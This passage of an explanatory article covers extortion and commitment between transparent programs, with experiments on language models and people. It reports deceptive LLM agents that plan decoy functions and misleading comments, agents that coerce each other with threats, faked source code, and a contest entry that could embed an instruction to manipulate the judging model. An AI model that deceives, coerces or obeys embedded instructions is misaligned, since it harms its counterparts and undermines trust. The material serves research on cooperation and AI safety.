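Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When the signals measured behaviour and programs required a probability of 80 per cent, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent, the threshold fell to 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

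These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Partial information also removes DupocBot's guarantee that nobody can exploit it. DupocBot can prove that certain opponents would cooperate, but the program it faces may not be one of them.

Duclaux and colleagues did not test extortion, and their results don't show that more transparency would reduce it, since a target that recognises a committed attacker has a reason to pay. In the running example, a target with partial information that has received a threat does better by paying if the chance that the attacker is committed is above 30 per cent, so an attacker can make paying the better choice without proving its commitment.

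### Private information

Opening a program to inspection can reveal more than its policy. If the attacker learns that the target would lose 10 by refusing, it can raise its demand from 3 to just under 10. The target therefore has a reason to show that it refuses threats without revealing how much it would lose by refusing. It may also want to learn the attacker's payoffs, which it needs to distinguish an extortionist from a bank.

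*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries in a territorial dispute. The first proposes a division of the territory without knowing how strong the second's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war.

The second country could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak site, but wouldn't risk one if it had to guess. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war even though both would have preferred an agreement based on accurate information.

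DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that reveal their private information only to programs that do the same, and that together carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these programs, showing that the equilibria include every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while being punished by players who share their information only with each other. As with Tennenholtz's theorem, these outcomes can include ones where one side extorts the other.

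An adapted version of GroundedFairBot lets programs disclose information and cooperate if the other side does, without having to match each other's text. A shared random signal makes the programs stop simulating each other at the same point. Each program still has a small chance of disclosing information or cooperating when the other side won't, so it remains slightly exploitable.

Sharing source code could reveal the private information before any program has decided to disclose it. One solution is to separate the decision-making code from the private data and show only the code. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other completely but report only what their programs decide. If a copy tries to send out anything another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

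### When one side has more computing power

One side may be able to analyse the other's program much more thoroughly. This is not always an advantage, as decision theorists have shown with a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor".

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it predicts that an agent will take that box alone. A second box always contains $1,000. If the agent cannot tell whether the predictor has filled the opaque box, it may have reason to take only that box, because a good predictor would have foreseen this choice and filled it.

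Suppose the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings it $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can follow this short argument, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent ends up with $1,000 instead of $1 million because it calculated the predictor's choice and then treated it as settled.

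As in a commitment race, a powerful target can make the same mistake with a simple attacker if it predicts that the attacker will be Always-threaten and then pays. The attacker can foresee this without simulating the target in detail. It only needs to know that the target will find out what it did and choose the best reply.

The target could avoid this by letting a simpler program decide for it. A weak attacker may be unable to analyse a large neural network, but it can read a short program that refuses every threat. The target would have to follow the short program's decision, whatever its own analysis later showed. The target's greater computing power might still help it choose which short program to submit.

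If the attacker has more computing power, it may be able to read the target's program while the target cannot read the attacker's. This is close to the first one-sided case, in which the target has a good reason to refuse and the attacker has little reason to commit. But the attacker will be deterred only if the target's policy is clear enough and the attacker realises that the target can't analyse its program.

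### Is this the code that runs?

A player may show one program and run another. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) mention that a player could supply fake source code or change its code after sharing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that it is also hard to prove that the shared code governs an agent's behaviour.

A target would benefit from displaying Always-refuse while running Pay-only-the-committed. Attackers that believed the display would leave it alone, and if a committed attacker threatened it anyway, it would lose 3 instead of 10. But if more than a quarter of the targets displaying Always-refuse would actually pay, committing to a threat is profitable on average. The display would then no longer deter attackers, and they would threaten the honest refusers too.

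Attackers can also fake their programs, by displaying Always-threaten but walking away if the target refuses. Their displays can be much less reliable than the target's and still work. The target does better by paying if more than 30 per cent of apparent commitments are real, while displays of refusal deter committed attackers only if more than 75 per cent are real.

A target therefore gains more than an attacker does from a reliable way to prove which code is running. A smart contract can provide this for a simple program. Such proof is harder for a program on a private computer, because the owner could pass the inspection and then replace the code.

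## What have experiments with programs, language models and people found?

Researchers have tested the parts of the defence separately, sometimes in games with no threats. Experiments with language models give the best evidence about recognising a program from its code, and experiments with people give better evidence about refusal, retaliation and deterrence.

### Predicting behaviour from code

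In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can predict what a program will do. They used 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect over many rounds. A model read each program's Python code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check.

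The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88 per cent of the time. Smaller models needed to be prompted to reason step by step. For example, this prompting raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 80 per cent.

The models might have relied on helpful names in the code, so the researchers also replaced almost every name with a meaningless string. The accuracy of o4-mini fell only to 84 per cent. An attacker can evade a list of known extortion programs by renaming a variable, but this would do little against a model like o4-mini. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

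An error rate of 12 to 16 per cent might be low enough for some purposes. In the running example, refusing was still better than paying when the attacker misread up to about 23 per cent of targets. But the people who wrote these 239 programs weren't trying to fool a reader, as an extortionist would. The test also covered only one opponent, and an attacker can prepare for a single test case. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

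### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write the programs. Two agents, both running Kimi K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. They played ten matches and could rewrite their programs after each one. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times. Before rewriting, an agent saw its opponent's last program and the record of play. The programs also received each other's current code when they ran.

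One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

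The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves against exploitation, and some could mislead their opponents whenever it helped.

The agents responded to attempts to exploit them. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and judged that only 9.9 per cent showed no reaction. The cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures and rarely tried to exploit anyone. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use decoys with any frequency. Cooperative agents earned moderately less against deceptive and purely score-maximising opponents, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

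Much of this adaptation came from experience, though. The programs used their opponent's current code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents learned from earlier matches. A target that faces a single large threat has no earlier matches to learn from. GPT-4o could read each agent's private plan, which the opponent couldn't, so its judgements show what the agents were attempting, not how easily an opponent could have detected it.

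One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent followed a predictable rule and ignored how other programs made decisions. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best response, and to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program predicted the opponent's moves but contained neither the decoy nor the misleading comments, so anyone who read the code could have found the prediction step.

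The researchers also used replicator dynamics to see which kind of agent would spread in a population that began with equal shares of all three. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so reading each other's code was not enough to eliminate deception.

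These experiments test recognition and, loosely, retaliation, since a program can defect against an opponent that exploits it. They don't test whether refusal deters extortion, because neither game lets a player demand payment under threat. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma simulations by Duclaux and colleagues.

In a further test, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each match cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and after a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. They did so although they were written separately, which avoids the main weakness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. But the instructions suggested checks such as counting how often "COOPERATE" appears in the opponent's code. Also, no opponent was trying to fool the other program,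 as the winner did in the tournament that Oesterheld described.

### Strategies written in plain language

In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a small online contest announced in November 2025, participants each described a strategy in a few paragraphs of ordinary writing instead of code. In every round, one strategy divided a sum between itself and another, which had no say. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both texts and applied the divider's strategy. Each strategy played both roles against the others.

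The announcement does not include participants' names or a winner, but individual rounds show how some strategies fared. One called "tiger" always kept all 60 units, and "friend-to-all" always split them equally. A third, "anti-exploiter", shared only with strategies that aimed for some kind of cooperation. Friend-to-all gave tiger 30 units even though tiger's greed was visible, while anti-exploiter responded to that greed by giving tiger nothing.

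It was less clear how to treat harmless strategies that share with everyone, such as "friend-to-all". In one tournament, a strategy called "conditional-cooperator", which was designed to avoid subsidising players that don't reciprocate, gave friend-to-all nothing. In a later tournament, where players could only split equally or take everything, a strategy with the same name and a similar aim split equally with friend-to-all. An honest creditor could run into the same problem.

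One reader of the announcement objected that the contest would reward writing that manipulates the model, regardless of the other strategy. For example, an entry could include an instruction to give it all the money. The organiser replied that entries were checked by hand and clear attempts at this were rejected. Using programs instead would have avoided the problem, but the organiser thought it was too hard to write one that could analyse another program complex enough to do its own analysis.

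The contest tests recognition and a form of refusal, since a strategy can withhold money from another that it classifies as exploitative. It doesn't test threats, because the recipient can't do anything to the player dividing the money.

### Threats between language models

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes tests in which one language-model agent tried to coerce another into approving something. The coercing agents made conditional threats in 54 per cent of the conversations, and in 65 per cent they punished the other agent to show what they could do. When an agent refused to approve after a threat, it identified the coercion in 80 per cent of cases, and in 77 per cent it said the coercion had no bearing on its assessment.

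This is evidence that language models can recognise open threats and refuse them. But these percentages cover only the refusals, so they don't measure how often threats succeeded. Agents that approved never gave the threat as their reason, although an agent could give in to a threat and cite a different reason.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested language models in scenarios with and without threats, but they were studying surrogate goals, not how to recognise an attacker from its code.

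### Extortionate strategies in repeated games

Experiments with people have a longer history, and some use "extortion" in a different sense. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced extortionate strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). A player using one cooperates often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but defects often enough to keep most of the gains. The player doesn't announce a threat or demand a payment.

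For example, suppose the payoffs are the same as in the experiment with Kimi K2. This program looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the program cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each player 1 per round. Press and Dyson showed that, over a long game, this program's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always cooperates, it averages about 1.91 and the program averages 3.73. If it always defects, both average 1. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, but it still earns less than the 3 that two cooperative players would each get.

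An opponent that keeps adjusting towards whatever scores best will eventually give in. Press and Dyson point out that an opponent that understands the strategy can instead treat the game as an ultimatum and hold out for a better share. As with Always-threaten, this works only if the other side, or whoever chose its program, changes course in response.

An opponent that holds out also loses less than the program does. Because the ratio is fixed, the program loses 0.3 for every 0.1 the opponent gives up by cooperating less. Retaliation in the running example has a similar advantage.

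In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested whether people would resist extortion. Participants played against computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. A generous program accepts the smaller share when cooperation breaks down.

Every extortionate program earned more than the person it played against. But people often refused to cooperate fully with these programs, which reduced their own earnings and the programs' earnings even more. As a result, the extortionate programs earned less on average than the generous ones. A player trying to maximize its own earnings, rather than beat each opponent, would therefore do better to be generous.

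This is good evidence that people will retaliate even when it lowers their own payoff, and that retaliation can make extortion unprofitable. The players had to infer the program's strategy from its moves, so the experiment didn't test code reading. It also didn't test deterrence, because the programs couldn't change their strategy when people punished them.

### When the potential victim makes the threat

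In *Threats*, a preliminary draft, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) studied deterrence more directly. Their experiment had 294 participants and let the potential victim threaten retaliation in advance.

The first player chose to share or to grab. In one version, sharing gave the first player $9 and the second $11, while grabbing gave the first $19 and the second $1. After a grab, the second player could accept the result or punish the first player by leaving both with nothing. Punishing cost the second player $1 in this version and up to $5 in others. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a non-binding message. In some games, the message came before the first player chose. In others, the first player had to grab twice to take the money, and the message came between the two grabs.

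Messages increased the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 per cent. In the games where the message came first, first players shared 66 per cent of the time after receiving a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. If people cared only about money, the messages would make no difference, because a second player would accept even $1 after a grab and any threat to punish would be a bluff.

When first players in those games grabbed despite a threat, second players punished them 43 per cent of the time, so most of the threats that were tested were not carried out. The rate was still higher than the 18 per cent seen when second players had sent some other kind of message. People who already intended to punish may have been more likely to make threats, but the link between threats and punishment remained when the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. Dufwenberg and colleagues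 also mention an earlier experiment in which people carried out only one of the five threats that were tested.

Threats may have worked so well, even though most were bluffs, because first players overestimated the chance of punishment. When messages came first, second players planned to punish a grab about 45 per cent of the time on average, but first players expected a rate of about 60 per cent. Grabbing brings the first player an extra $10 but risks losing everything. A first player who cared only about money would share if the chance of punishment was above 53 per cent in the version with payoffs of $9 and $19, or above 67 per cent in the version where punishment cost the second player most.

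So deterrence worked partly because people overestimated how likely others were to punish them. An attacker that could read its target's program accurately wouldn't make this mistake. On these averages, a readable program that punished 45 per cent of the time would not deter a first player who wanted only money, although a human who planned to punish just as often might.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the threats through anger. Someone who sends a threat thinks the other player is more likely to share, so a grab frustrates them more and punishment becomes more attractive. The participants' stated expectations fitted this account. It also gives some support to Baumann's suspicion that people find it fairly easy to commit to retaliating against a wrong.

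The second players gained from being able to send messages and the first players lost, but their combined earnings rose by $1.05 on average. Threats were useful here because they stopped people from grabbing money, which would have prompted punishment that destroyed it.

### Giving one side a destructive option

In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) instead gave one of two bargainers the power to harm. Pairs had 60 seconds to agree how to split 100 tokens, and could communicate only by making offers. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback payment that varied from round to round and that both knew in advance. The main experiment assigned 742 participants to groups, and they met different partners over 11 rounds.

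In one condition, one bargainer (the holder) could press a red button if the negotiation failed. This reduced the other person's payment to zero and the holder's to 9 tokens, whatever their fallbacks had been. In another condition, the holder had to activate the button before pressing it, and could do so during the negotiation as a warning. Activating it did not commit the holder to pressing it.

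Pressing the button always cost the holder at least 21 tokens and could not influence any later round, so a target that expected the holder to care only about money should have ignored the button. Eighty-five per cent of holders never pressed it, and more than 97 per cent of negotiations ended without a press.

The other bargainers still gave way, improving their next offers by about 8 tokens on average when a holder activated the button during a negotiation. People also made more agreements that destroyed value. When the two fallbacks added up to 110 or 120 tokens, the pair would have done better to walk away than to split 100, yet agreements were 24 percentage points more common when holders could activate the button than when there was no button.

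Across all rounds, holders did not earn significantly more than they would have without the button, and the other bargainers earned less. Some holders still pressed the button, and many of the extra agreements left less to divide. But these averages combine very different results. The table compares two situations from the condition in which holders could activate the button, with changes measured against the same situation without a button.

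| Fallback payments | Loss if the button is pressed | Change in average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 30, other 60 | Holder 21, other 60 | Holder +6.7, other −9.8 |
| Holder 60, other 30 | Holder 51, other 30 | Holder −0.3, other −0.4 |

The first situation is much closer to the running example, because the harmful act hurts the attacker far less than it hurts the target. Extortion worked here even without a binding commitment. The other bargainer averaged about 50 tokens, less than the 60 they would have got from a disagreement if there had been no button. Some of this loss came from holders who pressed the button. In the second situation, pressing the button hurt the holder more than the other person, and having the button made almost no difference.

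These results fit Baumann's conditions for successful extortion and show that many people don't simply refuse threats. The experiment doesn't test whether a firm policy of refusal would have deterred the holders, since bargainers had no way to commit to one or show it in advance.

As in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, people generally overestimated how often others would carry out the threat. They also expected holders to press the button more often if it had to be activated first, but the activation requirement made no difference overall.

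When Heinicke and colleagues asked holders why they had used the button, 29 per cent said they wanted to teach the other person a lesson, 26 per cent were curious, and 22 per cent were angry. A bargainer facing a person has to allow for motives like these.
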